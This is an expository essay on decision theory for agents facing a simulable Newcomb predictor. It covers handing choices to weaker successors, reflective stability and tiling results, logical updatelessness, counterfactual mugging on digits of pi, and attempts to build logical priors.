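Proof-based agents are better protected, because they mostly can't prove what they will do before they do it and so can't establish the first line. The step to the prediction can also fail. A comment on *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* notes that, in the formal models of ASP, the agent's theory does not prove that the predictor's theory is consistent. But this gap also prevents the agent from proving that one-boxing pays $1,000,000, so it blocks the inference only by removing the agent's reason to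 one-box.

### Two ways of believing that the box is full

If the agent can infer that the box is full, it may seem odd that simulating the predictor does any harm. A calculation with probabilities shows the difference. Take an evidential agent that is 99% sure it will take one box and thinks the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice it makes. The probability that the box is full is then:

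```
P(full) = 0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.9802
```

The agent is 98% sure that the box is full. But when it supposes that it takes both boxes, it also supposes that the predictor probably expected this, so the probability that the box is full falls to 1%. The agent therefore still prefers to take only one box.

If an agent is 98% confident that the closed box is full, running the predictor's program and getting the answer "one box" raises its confidence only to 100%. But the agent then concludes that the closed box would still be full if it took both boxes, so it takes both. A predictor that foresees this leaves the closed box empty.

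The inference gives the agent a reason to believe that the box is full only as long as it will take one box, whereas a record of the predictor's run gives it a reason that holds whatever it does. Someone who defends declining to compute can therefore say that the agent may be very confident that the box is full, and is avoiding only a proof of this that would still hold if it changed its choice.

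Even this description has a problem if the agent becomes completely certain of its choice. Demski and Garrabrant point out that the agent then can't use conditional probability to evaluate the alternative. To find the probability that the box is full if it takes both boxes, it would have to divide by the probability that it takes both boxes, which is zero, so the result is undefined. The agent needs another way to work out what two-boxing would lead to, and preventing it from running the predictor's program doesn't provide one.

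Another reader of Slepnev's post proposed that the agent should take one box while fully expecting it to be empty. This replaces ignorance with a false belief. If the predictor can foresee that the agent will take one box, it fills the box, and the agent can work this out with the five-line inference. The agent can keep expecting an empty box only if something stops it from drawing this easy conclusion, just as something would have to stop it from learning the first digit of pi.

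### Having a proof and acting on it

An agent that is nearly certain the box is full and still leaves $1,000 behind has separated what it believes from what it acts on. Commenters on Slepnev's post had already drawn this distinction. One asked what would happen if an updateless agent proved that using any proof longer than some length N results in only $1,000, and whether the model allowed that much self-reference.

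The reply was that the model allowed this, but that the decision theories of the time could not respond to such a result by declining to produce the long proof. In any case, the problem was that the agent used the proof, not that it produced it. An agent could produce the long proof and ignore it, having also proved that using it would leave it worse off. That agent would succeed in ASP, but no decision theory at the time had rules of this kind.

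The contributor who had asked the question then suggested that if a proof could take its own length as a premise, the proven payoff could depend on that length. The agent and the predictor could both prove that acting on too long a proof leads to $1,000 or nothing, so the agent would choose a shorter proof that leads to $1,000,000. The contributor was not sure this was correct. Slepnev replied that he would like a decision theory that did such things automatically when needed, but that the one in his formalization did not.

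A proof can refer to its own length without paradox. Its text can include the statement "this proof has 20,000 characters", and its writer can add filler lines until the statement is true. Such self-reference is attractive because it could replace the designer's fixed limit. If the agent could prove which lengths are too long for a given predictor, the limit would follow from the description of the problem.

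It is less clear that such proofs would make the agent choose correctly. Suppose the agent has a 20,000-character proof that acting on a proof of this length leads to $1,000,000. Suppose it also has a short proof that acting on any proof of more than a million characters leads to at most $1,000. If it keeps searching and the box is full, it will eventually find a proof of about a billion characters that writes out the predictor's run and shows that two-boxing pays $1,001,000.

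The long proof is consistent with the warning against using it. If the agent takes one box because of the short proof, it never acts on a long one, so any statement about what happens if it does is trivially true. The statement about two-boxing is true for the same reason. An agent that simply chooses the action with the largest payoff it can prove will take both boxes, expecting $1,001,000. The predictor will have foreseen this and left the box empty.

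To avoid this, the agent needs a rule that gives the warning priority over the long proof. With that rule, finding the long proof does no harm. The proposal therefore controls which proofs the agent acts on, and the agent doesn't have to remain ignorant of anything.

Another suggestion under the post was to have the agent calculate more, not less. The agent would run the predictor on two versions of itself, one that reasons its way to taking two boxes and one that takes one box for whatever reason. It would see that the one-boxing version does better and so take one box, and the predictor would foresee this. Nesov's and Mennen's proposals both prevent the agent from learning the prediction, but this agent learns what the predictor would do in both cases. It succeeds only if it still takes one box after working out which version the predictor took it to be. An agent that can do this has no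 reason to avoid the calculation, though the suggestion doesn't include a way to build one.

### When ignorance is still useful

An examiner covers the names on exam scripts as a precaution against being influenced by them, without claiming that nobody could read a name and mark fairly. An agent that can't trust itself to disregard what it knows can decline to compute as a similar precaution.

We can put a rough value on this precaution. Let *t* be the probability that the agent would take both boxes after calculating the prediction, and suppose that the predictor can foresee whether it would. The agent's expected payoffs are:

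```
stay ignorant and take one box:   $1,000,000
calculate the prediction:         $1,000,000 − t × $999,000
```

For Drescher's agent, *t* is 1, so staying ignorant is worth $999,000. It is worth $9,990 for an agent that gives in 1% of the time, and nothing for one that never gives in. The calculation may also have some other use. In the variant that Mennen considered, for example, an agent earns an extra $500 for printing the predictor's run, and it should give up that money only if *t* is more than about 0.05%.

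Declining to simulate the predictor protects only some agents. It does not help an agent that would take both boxes as soon as it inferred from its own choice that the closed box was full, just as covering the names on exam papers does not help an examiner who recognizes the handwriting. The table compares how three agents respond when they learn that the box is full by simulating the predictor and when they infer it from their own choice.

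| Agent | Infers from its own choice that the box is full | Calculates that the box is full | Does declining to calculate help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal agent | Takes both boxes | Takes both boxes | No |
| Drescher's agent | Takes one box | Takes both boxes | Yes |
| Agent that disregards the calculation | Takes one box | Takes one box | No |

Drescher's agent benefits from refusing the derivation because it can stick to taking one box when its belief depends on its choice, but not when it has an independent proof. An agent that disregards the calculation can avoid the same loss and can also handle the locked boxes that defeat Mennen's algorithm. It runs the predictor's program, reads off the code and opens only the closed box.

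## Handing the choice to a weaker successor

An agent that declines to calculate the prediction must keep declining until it acts. Suppose again that the agent can run 10¹² steps of computation, that the predictor can run 10⁹, and that the agent decides to take one box after 10⁶. Taking the box immediately would leave it no time to reconsider, but if it has to wait until morning, it could use its remaining steps, almost all of the 10¹², to calculate the prediction overnight.

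As long as the agent thinks that running the predictor's program goes with an empty box, it has the same reason not to run it at midnight as it had in the evening. But by midnight it may have concluded that the predictor could follow its quick decision, though not a whole night's thinking. It would then think the box is equally likely to be full whether or not it runs the program now, so running it seems harmless, and taking both boxes adds $1,000. A predictor that can foresee this change of mind leaves the box empty.

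The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) defines a dynamic choice problem as a series of choices that serves someone's concerns badly, although each choice seems to serve them well. One common cause is a preference that reverses as a reward gets closer. The agent in ASP wants the same money all night, but it changes its mind about which of its choices the predictor could foresee.

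A plan to hold back can also fail gradually. The encyclopedia describes a puzzle by the philosopher Warren Quinn about a man who wears an electrical device with 1,001 settings. Once a week he may move up one setting for $10,000, but he can never permanently go back. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so every move looks worthwhile, but together the moves leave him in excruciating pain. Similarly, an agent that can use a partial record of the predictor's run may see no harm in one more step, because almost no single step reveals the output.

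### Sophisticated and resolute choice

A sophisticated agent takes its own later behaviour as given when it plans. In the evening, it foresees that it will change its mind at midnight, so it doesn't count "wait, then take one box" among its options. It expects to take both boxes and get $1,000 unless it can commit in advance to taking one. If the predictor would foresee the commitment too, making it is worth up to $999,000.

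A resolute agent adopts the best plan and then follows it because that was its plan, even if a fresh comparison at midnight would favour something else. It needs no outside restraint. Some philosophers see resoluteness as a power to bind oneself by an inner commitment. Others think a resolute agent's preferences already take its earlier plan into account, so it has no temptation to overcome.

An agent that can keep to any plan doesn't need to avoid learning the prediction. But some agents may be able to stick to a plan not to calculate it, yet be unable to ignore the result once they have it, just as some people can walk past a cake shop but can't resist a cake at home.

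The predictor has to be able to recognize the agent's resoluteness. If the agent's code stores its first decision and later outputs it without reconsidering, the predictor can establish this in a few lines of reasoning. But if the agent keeps reconsidering through the night and happens to reach the same answer each time, the predictor may have to follow far more than 10⁹ steps to find that out.

### Conditions for a successful handover

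A sophisticated agent could give up the computing power that would tempt it to take both boxes. It could rewrite itself as a program too weak to simulate the predictor, or keep its body and hardware and hand only the choice of boxes to such a program. If the successor reasons like the slow agent in Drescher's problem, it takes one box, and a predictor that foresaw the handover and the choice fills that box.

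The predictor must be able to foresee both the handover and the successor's choice, so the reasoning behind each has to be short. If the agent spends 10¹¹ steps designing an ideal successor, a predictor that simulates the agent never reaches the handover, however simple the successor is.

The predictor must also be able to check that the successor is weak, which is easy if a counter halts the program after 10⁶ steps. But a step limit doesn't guarantee that the successor won't learn the prediction, because it might find it in memory shared with the original agent or work it out by a shortcut. In the earlier example based on Critch's estimate of proof lengths, a successor that can search proofs of a million characters is far too weak to simulate the predictor, but its proof search is still powerful enough to make it lose.

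The handoff works only if no stronger part of the agent can override the successor. If the original agent keeps running and can switch the successor off, it can calculate the prediction at midnight, find the box full, and take back control to collect the extra $1,000. The predictor then has to predict the original agent.

The simplest successor that meets these conditions is a one-line program that returns "one box". Its memory could even contain the prediction, which it never uses. The successor's weakness does not matter in this case, since the agent has simply committed itself to an action.

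A successor that can reason is useful only when something remains to be decided. For example, the agent may not know in the evening whether it faces Drescher's predictor or a program that always returns "two boxes". Against the program, the one-line successor would take one box and get nothing, while a weak reasoner could read the program, see that its output was fixed, and take both boxes for $1,000.

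If the agent rewrites itself completely, it loses whatever else it could have earned with 10¹² steps. It can avoid that loss by delegating only the choice of boxes, but then it needs a barrier that it can't remove overnight.

### Delegation in economics

Economists have studied a similar strategy, in which someone gains by letting another person act for them. Koçkesen and Ok (2002), in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, trace the idea to Thomas Schelling's 1960 work and illustrate it with a bargaining game. Player 1 makes a low or a high offer, and player 2 accepts or rejects it. If player 2 accepts a low offer, player 1 gets $5 and player 2 gets $1. Accepting a high offer reverses these amounts. If player 2 rejects either offer, both get nothing. Player 2 would accept $1 rather than get nothing, so player 1 makes the low offer.

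Player 2 can do better by hiring a delegate whose contract pays her only if she rejects a low offer or accepts a high one. If player 1 can read the contract, player 1 expects the delegate to reject a low offer and so makes the high one. Player 2 then gets $5 minus the delegate's fee and the cost of hiring her. If these total $1, player 2 ends up with $4 instead of the $1 she would get without a delegate. Delegation is worthwhile if they total less than $4.

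An outcome is Pareto optimal if no other outcome would help one player without hurting another. *Observable Contracts* (Fershtman, Judd and Kalai, 1991) proves that when players act through delegates and everyone knows the delegates' contracts, suitable contracts can make any such outcome the only equilibrium that doesn't depend on empty threats.

Secret contracts are much less powerful. Michael Katz showed in 1991 that if outsiders can't observe the contracts, a game has the same Nash equilibrium outcomes (those where no player could gain by changing only their own strategy) with delegation as without it. In ASP, the predictor has to foresee the handover instead of observing it. If it fails to, the agent ends up $1,000 worse off than if it had taken both boxes itself.

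Koçkesen and Ok found that delegation can still help if player 1 sees that there is a delegate but can't see the contract. Player 1 might suspect that the contract pays the delegate for accepting any offer. If the chance of that is at least one in five, a low offer brings player 1 an average of $1 or more, which is at least as good as a high offer. But Koçkesen and Ok argue that this suspicion is unreasonable, because nobody would pay for a delegate who does exactly what they would have done themselves. A weak predictor might reason the same way about an agent it knows will hand over its choice, even if it can't analyze the successor's code.

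The argument assumes that player 2 and the delegate can't renegotiate the contract once the game begins. Similarly, the original agent must be unable to override its successor. If player 2 could secretly tell the delegate to accept a low offer after all, player 1 would have less reason to make a high one.

Delegation can also go wrong if both sides use it. In the game of dividing $10, which Soares and Fallenstein also discuss, the powerful agent settles for $1 because it foresees that the human will claim $9. If the agent could visibly hand the choice to a program that always claims $9, the human would have to settle for $1 instead. If both delegate to such programs, their claims total $18, more than the $10 available, so neither gets anything.

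In the bargaining game, player 2 hires the delegate before player 1 makes an offer, so hiring her can cause a better offer. In ASP, however, the predictor has already made its prediction when the agent starts to think. Whether an agent would hand over its choice therefore depends on how it reasons about a prediction that already exists.

### Wanting a successor unlike oneself

Researchers use "Son of X" to mean the program that an agent following decision theory X would choose to become. The agent is reflectively stable if it would not choose to replace X, in which case Son of X is X.

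Causal decision theory lacks this property. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a causal agent that is about to be copied and then play the Prisoner's Dilemma against its copy. Each receives 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If the agent doesn't change itself before the copying, both versions will defect. If it first rewrites itself to cooperate, the copy will cooperate too, so causal decision theory recommends the rewrite. Once the copy exists, however, rewriting one version no longer causes the other to change, so the theory recommends leaving the code alone.

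Son of causal decision theory therefore takes one box if the predictor examined the agent after the rewrite, because the rewrite could affect that prediction. It takes both boxes if the predictor worked from the agent's earlier code.

Soares and Fallenstein show how somecould exploit this. A researcher has a copy of an agent's original code and can release a virus that would cost each of them $150 million unless the agent pays the researcher $100 million. The researcher will release the virus only if confident that the agent would pay. The agent can rewrite itself to refuse payment, but a causal agent sees no benefit in this because it regards the researcher's forecast, which comes from the old code, as independent of what it does now. If the virus comes, refusing would cost it an extra $50 million, so it might even pay $49 million to avoid the rewrite. The researcher can deduce all this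 from the old code, so the researcher releases the virus and collects the money.

Drescher's predictor also works from the agent's original code, so a causal agent in ASP has no reason to hand the choice over to a one-boxer. His updateless agent has one if it hasn't yet calculated the prediction, because it treats its decision to hand over the choice as something the predictor has deduced. The updateless agent would pay to be replaced by a weaker program, so it isn't reflectively stable.

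Although its successor follows the same decision theory, the agent gives up computing power because of what that theory would recommend to an agent that had it. If the theory didn't let the calculated prediction change the agent's choice, the agent could keep all of its power and still take one box.

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) treat reflective stability as a condition of rationality, because a decision theory that recommends switching to another is in some sense inconsistent. In practice, the designer of an agent that switches also has to work out what it will turn into before knowing what it will do. If the designer had a good reason to want the successor's behaviour, it would be simpler to build an agent that behaves that way from the start.

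Defenders of self-modification reply that anyone who trusts an agent's decisions should also trust its decision to replace itself. This may be enough if the agent replaces itself in time, which in ASP means before the predictor can no longer follow its reasoning. A designer who relies on the agent to repair itself is therefore relying on its earliest and least informed judgments.

An agent that wants to change itself doesn't always have a bad decision theory. *Algorithm-dependent problems with self-modification* describes a mother who offers to pay for lunch if her child, an agent that can edit its own mind, becomes disgusted by meat. She can tell whether the change is real. Accepting the offer doesn't show that the child makes decisions badly, because she is paying for the change itself. A proof that a good decision theory never recommends its own replacement must first exclude offers like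 hers.

### The 2025 stability theorem

*Understanding Trust* excludes them with a precise fairness assumption. The paper is motivated by AI safety, where developers want an AI system to keep the desirable properties they gave it even if it gains the ability to rewrite itself. Demski and colleagues say that a set of properties "tiles" if an agent with those properties has no motive to change them, as a pattern of tiles repeats across a floor.

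In their model, the agent's observations include its memories. Some actions are self-modifying, meaning they force particular responses to later observations. Each self-modifying action has a counterpart that looks the same from outside but doesn't modify the agent. For example, a robot might apply a soldering iron to its circuits or only pretend to.

The effective policy is what the agent outwardly does once all of its modifications have taken effect. To find it, one replaces each self-modifying action with its harmless twin and writes the forced responses directly into the policy. In ASP, a handover and its effective policy might look like this:

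| | In the evening | In the morning |
|---|---|---|
| Original policy | Install a program that will take one box | Take both boxes, unless the program prevents it |
| Effective policy | Pretend to install the program | Take one box |

The assumption, called Policy Fairness, is that two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected payoff. If eff(π) stands for the effective policy of π, and E(π) for the payoff that the agent expects from having policy π, it can be written as:

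```
if eff(π₁) = eff(π₂), then E(π₁) = E(π₂)
```

The theorem concerns UDT 1.1, a version of updateless decision theory that Wei Dai proposed in 2010. It compares complete policies by their expected payoffs, using the agent's original beliefs, and adopts the best. Under Policy Fairness, UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a policy that modifies the agent. The proof takes only a few lines:

1. Let *m* be any self-modifying policy. Its effective policy, eff(*m*), contains no self-modification.
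2. Finding the effective policy a second time therefore changes nothing, so eff(eff(*m*)) = eff(*m*).
3. The policies *m* and eff(*m*) thus have the same effective policy, and by Policy Fairness they have the same expected payoff.
4. So for every policy that modifies the agent, there is one just as good that does not.

An agent of this kind does not need to install a one-boxing program, because it can get the same result by taking one box itself.

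### Whether ASP meets the fairness assumption

Whether Policy Fairness holds in ASP depends on what the agent believes when it compares policies and on what the predictor can check. In all three cases in the table, the predictor foresees a handover to a simple one-boxing program.

| The agent's original beliefs | What the predictor can verify | Does Policy Fairness hold? | What UDT 1.1 does | Payoff |
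|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already include the prediction | That the agent will take both boxes | Yes | Takes both boxes itself | $1,000 |
| Leave the prediction open | A firm rule to one-box, or a handover | Yes | Takes one box itself | $1,000,000 |
| Leave the prediction open | Only a handover | No | Hands over | $1,000,000 |

If the agent's original beliefs already include the prediction, the contents of the box are the same under every policy. The payoff then depends only on how many boxes the agent takes, so Policy Fairness holds and the theorem applies. The agent doesn't want a one-boxing successor, because that would only cost it $1,000. It is reflectively stable but still loses nearly a million dollars, so reflective stability alone is no evidence that an agent handles ASP well.

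If the predictor has not yet made its prediction and can recognize a firm rule as easily as a handover, the agent expects $1,000,000 from either, and it can follow the rule without changing itself. This is the case where the theorem gives the strongest reason not to hand the choice to a weaker successor.

The assumption fails when the predictor can analyze a weak program but not a strong one that behaves the same way. The effective policy is the same in both cases, but the agent expects $1,000,000 if it installs the successor and $0 if it only pretends to and then takes one box. An Omega that searches short ZFC proofs, as in *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor*, could distinguish the two. It can easily prove that a one-line program takes one box, but it may find no short proof that a program does so after an enormous search.

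This same feature led Leong to call ASP unfair. An agent that meets such a predictor has a reason to weaken itself, but that is because the predictor rewards programs that are easy to read, much as the mother rewards a change of taste.

### Agents that are not logically omniscient

Demski and colleagues find their first theorem unsatisfying because UDT 1.1 settles every response in one calculation, so it never has to trust a later decision. A realistic agent thinks further when a situation arises. They therefore want results that satisfy what Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called the Vingean Principle, which says that an agent should be able to trust a later self whose actions it can't predict.

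UDT 1.0, Dai's original version, chooses each response separately, so it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose a UDT 1.0 agent has to press a red or a green button on each of two turns, and its memory of the first press is erased before the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it knows it is on its second turn and believes it probably pressed red on its first, it presses red again. The agent could then have a reason to rewrite itself as UDT 1.1.

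One theorem excludes such traps by assuming that if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, then each of that policy's responses, considered alone, also looks at least as good. Demski and colleagues think this is too close to assuming that the agent's decisions are good.

Another theorem replaces that assumption with several narrower ones. The agent knows that it will follow the rule of UDT 1.0 but need not know which action the rule will select. Each self-modification may fix only one later response. The most demanding assumption, "Faith in Joint Argmax", requires the agent to value its future best choice at least as highly as if it already knew that choice. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move.

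These theorems also assume that the agent evaluates every response using its original beliefs. Drescher's agent doesn't do this after it has run the predictor's program, because it then compares its options using beliefs that include the result. The theorems therefore don't show that the agent in the evening should trust the agent it will be at midnight.

Demski and colleagues start from logical induction to extend their results to an agent that is uncertain about calculations. They identify several things such an agent would need, including protection from its own early beliefs, which can be almost arbitrary. It should act on what it works out later unless it has a good reason not to.

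They illustrate this with a gamble called counterfactual mugging. A perfect predictor tosses a coin and asks for $10 if it lands heads. If it lands tails, the predictor pays $100 to an agent that would have handed over the $10. Suppose the coin has an unknown bias and the agent sees some practice tosses. If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after those particular tosses, the agent should use them to estimate the chance of heads and pay if that chance is below 10/11. If the predictor averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore the ones it did see and treat the coin as fair. By analogy, an agent should use the result of a calculation when the predictor also takes that result as given in its reasoning about the agent.

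The agent would also need a substitute for observations, because thinking changes its beliefs without giving it anything new to observe. Demski and colleagues propose using the agent's entire belief state. But a logical inductor has not yet assigned a probability to any statement long enough to list all its current probabilities. They describe an unpublished modification by Sam Eisenstat that deals with this, and conjecture that, with further conditions on how the agent's beliefs fit together, a version of UDT 1.0 would tile.

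*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* extends the work to an agent that can make mistakes about its own future choices. If the agent misjudges the value of its later best choice by at most ε, and the other assumptions hold exactly, no self-modification looks better than the best alternative by more than ε. For an agent that learns over many rounds, the average advantage it sees in modifying itself shrinks to zero, under conditions on its learning and on how its choices interact.

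We can infer little about a single encounter from an average of this kind. If an agent overestimates the benefit of rewriting itself by half of the largest possible payoff in each of its first ten rounds, and never again, its average error after 1,000 rounds is only 0.5% of that payoff, but it could still have rewritten itself in the first round. The result also keeps a fairness assumption, so it doesn't cover a predictor that can verify only weak programs.

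The paper leaves open the case closest to a handover in ASP, where the successor is a weaker program that does its own reasoning. The paper's proofs require the agent and its modified successor to share one system of beliefs, but this program would arrive at different probabilities. The original agent would then have to judge decisions based on beliefs it doesn't share. The paper suggests that the agent might pass on the questions its successor must learn to answer accurately, along with a commitment to learn to answer them, instead of trying to forecast what the successor will do.

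## Knowing a logical fact without letting it change the choice

An agent that hands its choice to a weaker program gives up computing power because it can't trust itself with the result of a long calculation. A logically updateless agent could keep that power and do the calculation. It uses the probabilities it had before calculating to rank policies, each of which assigns an action to every possible result. It then follows the best policy, whatever the result.

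In ASP, a policy of this kind specifies how many boxes the agent takes after each possible output of the predictor's program. The table shows all four policies for a predictor that fills the closed box only if it can deduce that the agent will take one box.

| Policy | Output of the predictor's program | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| One box after either output | "One box" | $1,000,000 |
| Both boxes after either output | "Two boxes" | $1,000 |
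| One box after "one box", both after "two boxes" | Depends on how the predictor reasons | $1,000,000 or $1,000 |
| Both boxes after "one box", one after "two boxes" | "Two boxes" | $0 |

A logically updateless agent adopts the policy of taking one box whatever the predictor's program outputs. It runs the program, reads "one box", and knows that the closed box is full, but it still leaves the $1,000 in the other box.

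*Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (Soto, 2024) portrays updateless agents as sometimes scared of information. Yudkowsky objected in the post's discussion that such an agent never needs to stay ignorant because, whatever it learns, it responds as its past self would have wanted. Soto agreed but added that the past self still has to decide in advance which actions may depend on which information, and that agents with different early beliefs will decide this differently.

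### A bet on a digit of pi

In ASP, the agent gives up $1,000 and gets $1,000,000 in the same world. It needs more restraint to lose money in the real world for the sake of a world that is mathematically impossible.

Counterfactual mugging, the gamble in which a perfect predictor tosses a coin, becomes such a case if a digit of pi replaces the coin. Nesov described this version in *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*. If the digit is even, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If the digit is odd, the predictor pays $100 to an agent that would have handed over the $10 had the digit been even. An agent that refuses to pay gets nothing either way. An agent that is willing to pay can expect:

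```
before it knows the digit:        1/2 × $100 − 1/2 × $10 = $45
after it learns the digit is even:                        −$10
```

More generally, if the agent assigns probability *p* to the digit being even, being willing to pay is worth $100 − $110*p*. For an agent that always uses its latest probabilities, a calculation that gradually raises *p* therefore turns a good deal into a bad one.

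| Probability that the digit is even | Value of being willing to pay |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | $45 |
| 0.9 | $1 |
| 0.95 | −$4.50 |
| 1 | −$10 |

A logically updateless agent keeps using the top row, so it pays even after it has checked that the digit is even.

In *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, Slepnev argues for paying. An AI that can't yet calculate the digit must write a program to face the gamble in its place. The program will be able to calculate the digit, and the AI will receive whatever the program earns. The AI only has to decide whether the program should pay if asked. With the stakes above, this is the same as deciding whether to accept a bet that wins $100 if the digit is odd and loses $10 if it is even. An AI that would accept this bet should write a program that pays.

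If the AI itself would refuse to pay after calculating the digit, it has written a successor that decides differently than it does, so it isn't reflectively stable. To be stable, it would have to keep its original probabilities for mathematical statements forever. Slepnev found this startling. The digit may be as obvious to the program as 2 + 2 = 4, yet it would pay to benefit a world where 2 + 2 = 5.

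A logically updateless agent sets aside only the mathematical facts it didn't know when it chose its policy. A commenter on Slepnev's post noted that if the digit had been obvious from the start, the AI would never have accepted the bet.

### What the agent would do if the digit were different

When the digit is odd, the predictor has to work out what the agent would have done if the digit had been even. This is easy with a coin, because the predictor can run the agent's program with "heads" as the input. But if the agent calculates the digit itself, it will get an odd digit every time the predictor runs its program.

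Nesov suggested that the predictor edit the program first. The 10,001st decimal digit of pi is 5. Suppose an agent pays only if the digit is odd:

```
the agent's program:       if is_odd(pi_digit(10001)): pay()
what the predictor tests:  if False: pay()
```

If the predictor ran the original program, it would see the agent pay, but only because the digit is odd. The edited program shows that the agent would refuse if the digit were even, so the predictor doesn't reward the agent.

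Wei Dai asked whether the agent should also pay if the predictor asked about the number 0 instead of a digit of pi, and how anyone could compute what would happen if 0 were odd. He concluded that there is no objective answer to what a given program would do if a mathematical fact were different, because the answer depends on how the predictor makes its edits. An agent that knew the predictor's method could rewrite itself to give the answer that is rewarded, so no decision theory would be reflectively stable in every such problem. Dai pointed out that the difficulty disappears if the predictor asks what the agent would do after being *told* that the digit was even, because the predictor then only has to run the program on that input.

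Nesov replied that the two cases differ in degree. An agent's knowledge of the 10,001st digit comes from one procedure, which is easy to find and replace, while the fact that 1 is odd affects almost everything the agent does with numbers. He thought the same method could in principle work for both.

Slepnev later considered having the predictor compare the lengths of proofs. If "the digit is even, so the agent pays" has a much shorter proof than "the digit is even, so the agent refuses", the predictor would conclude that the agent pays. Both statements are true when the digit is odd, since a false statement implies everything, but the second may be provable only by first calculating the digit. A commenter objected that some digits might have very short proofs. The agent then couldn't make the proof that it pays any shorter, and would lose the reward.

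### Why an agent can't simply return to its earlier beliefs

An updateless agent can ignore the result of a coin toss because it has a prior, the probabilities it started with. In the usual models, it begins with a complete list of possible worlds and knows what each policy would earn in each of them. Seeing the coin only tells it which of these worlds it is in and doesn't change the list, so the agent can still rank policies as it did before the toss.

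A calculation can change which worlds the agent considers possible. Before calculating the 10,001st digit of pi, the agent treats worlds where the digit is even and worlds where it is odd as possible, but one of these groups is contradictory. It isn't clear what else would be true in a contradictory world. If the digit were even, every method of computing pi might have to go differently at some step, and perhaps ordinary multiplication would too. The agent's payoff also depends on arithmetic. Soares and Fallenstein ask which laws of logic fail in such a world and how the failure affects other statements, and they suspect that these questions may not be meaningful.

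The agent could save a copy of its early probabilities and keep consulting it. But the agent had done little reasoning when it formed those probabilities, so they may be poor estimates of what a complicated policy would earn. Demski and Garrabrant note that updateless decision theory makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every situation it might face. An agent can't foresee all of them before it has done its mathematics.

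### Garrabrant's secret bit

Scott Garrabrant described a version of this problem for logical inductors in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*. An agent can take $5 or $10. It knows a secret bit, *b*, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The predictor is a much more powerful reasoner but doesn't know *b*. If *b* is 1, the agent also gets a large reward, provided the predictor expects the agent would have taken the $5 if *b* had been 0.

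Suppose the reward is $100 and the predictor is always right about what the agent would do for each value of *b*. The agent has four policies:

| If *b* is 0 | If *b* is 1 | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Take $10 | Take $10 | $10 |
| Take $5 | Take $5 | $55 |
| Take $5 | Take $10 | $57.50 |
| Take $10 | Take $5 | $7.50 |

The best policy is to take the $5 when *b* is 0 and the $10 when *b* is 1. If the reward is more than $5, this policy beats always taking the $10.

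An agent that learns from experience will nevertheless come to take the $10 every time, because doing so earns $5 more in every round. When *b* is 0, there is no reward to win. When *b* is 1, the reward depends on what the agent would have done if *b* had been 0, which it can't affect now. Making the predictor more powerful doesn't help, because its forecast is already correct.

The agent is in the same position as Alice in the card game, who does better on average by hiding a low card, even though showing it would help her in that round. Garrabrant compares the problem to keeping plausible deniability. Someone who has no secret may still refuse to answer a question, even though refusing hurts them socially, so that refusing gives nothing away when they do have a secret.

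Before the agent learns *b*, it would like to commit to taking the $5 if *b* turns out to be 0. An agent that would otherwise always take the $10 therefore has a reason to change its decision theory. If *b* were an ordinary observation, updateless decision theory would solve the problem by choosing the third policy in the table. But in Garrabrant's model, *b* is the truth value of a sentence that the agent's logical inductor has already learned. The inductor's beliefs do not consist of a prior and a list of evidence, so the agent can't remove this one fact and recover what it believed before.

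### A weak agent directing a stronger one

In *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* (2017), Garrabrant argued that the difficulty arises because the earlier and later selves differ in ability. Robust delegation is his term for the problem of getting a more powerful agent to do what a limited agent wants. His main example is a person designing an AI system more capable than they are.

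When an agent only has to ignore observations, its earliest self is as capable as any later one. That earliest self can work out the best response to everything it might see and write the responses in a table, which its later selves can follow without thinking.

When calculations matter, the later selves know more mathematics than the first one. The first self can't write a table covering every result they might reach, and it couldn't judge the entries if it did. It has to choose a complicated program to run later without fully understanding what the program will do. A reflectively stable agent also can't let its later selves pursue different aims from its earlier ones. Garrabrant concluded that a single "center of control" must therefore direct the agent throughout its existence. This center has to be simple enough for the weak early self to follow, and the powerful later self has to keep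 working on the center's behalf.

This is the reverse of handing the choice of boxes to a weaker successor, which the original agent may be able to analyze completely. In ASP, the early self can avoid most of the difficulty because its instruction is simple. It can tell its later self to take one box, whatever that self finds, without understanding how the later self will simulate the predictor. But it must recognize early on that this is the right instruction, and in less familiar problems the best instruction may depend on mathematics that only the later self can do.

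### The 2013 workshop

At a MIRI workshop in September 2013, Slepnev and the AI researcher Paul Christiano tried to build a prior that an agent could keep while it learned mathematics. Slepnev described their attempts in *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop*. They wanted an agent that would pay in the logical version of counterfactual mugging but still calculate the digit before accepting an ordinary bet on it.

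Calculation is useful in an ordinary bet. Suppose a bet wins $12 if a digit the agent can calculate is even and loses $10 if it is odd. If even and odd seem equally likely beforehand, accepting the bet without calculating is worth $1 on average. Calculating the digit first and accepting only if it is even is worth $6 on average. An agent that ignored all calculations would miss the extra $5.

Their first attempt built theories by adding one axiom at a time and rejecting only those with a *short* proof of a contradiction. This could allow a theory with a wrong digit of pi, because the proof that the digit is wrong is long. But sometimes both a statement and its negation led to a short contradiction, and the construction could not continue. They could go back and adjust the earlier probabilities, but they had no guarantee that the probabilities would ever converge.

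They then tried scoring each complete theory by how many consistency tests it passed. One statement counted as implying another if adding the second didn't lower the best score that a theory containing the first could get. This rule made PA imply both that PA is consistent and that it is inconsistent, because either statement can be added to PA without producing a contradiction.

The third attempt used random proofs. The agent considers several theories, some of which may be inconsistent, such as PA with the added axiom that the billionth digit of pi is even. It draws proofs at random, with a probability that depends on their length, and discards the invalid ones. Among the remaining proofs that a given choice leads to some payoff, the share that end in a particular payoff is the probability of that payoff. These probabilities behave properly even if the theory contains a contradiction.

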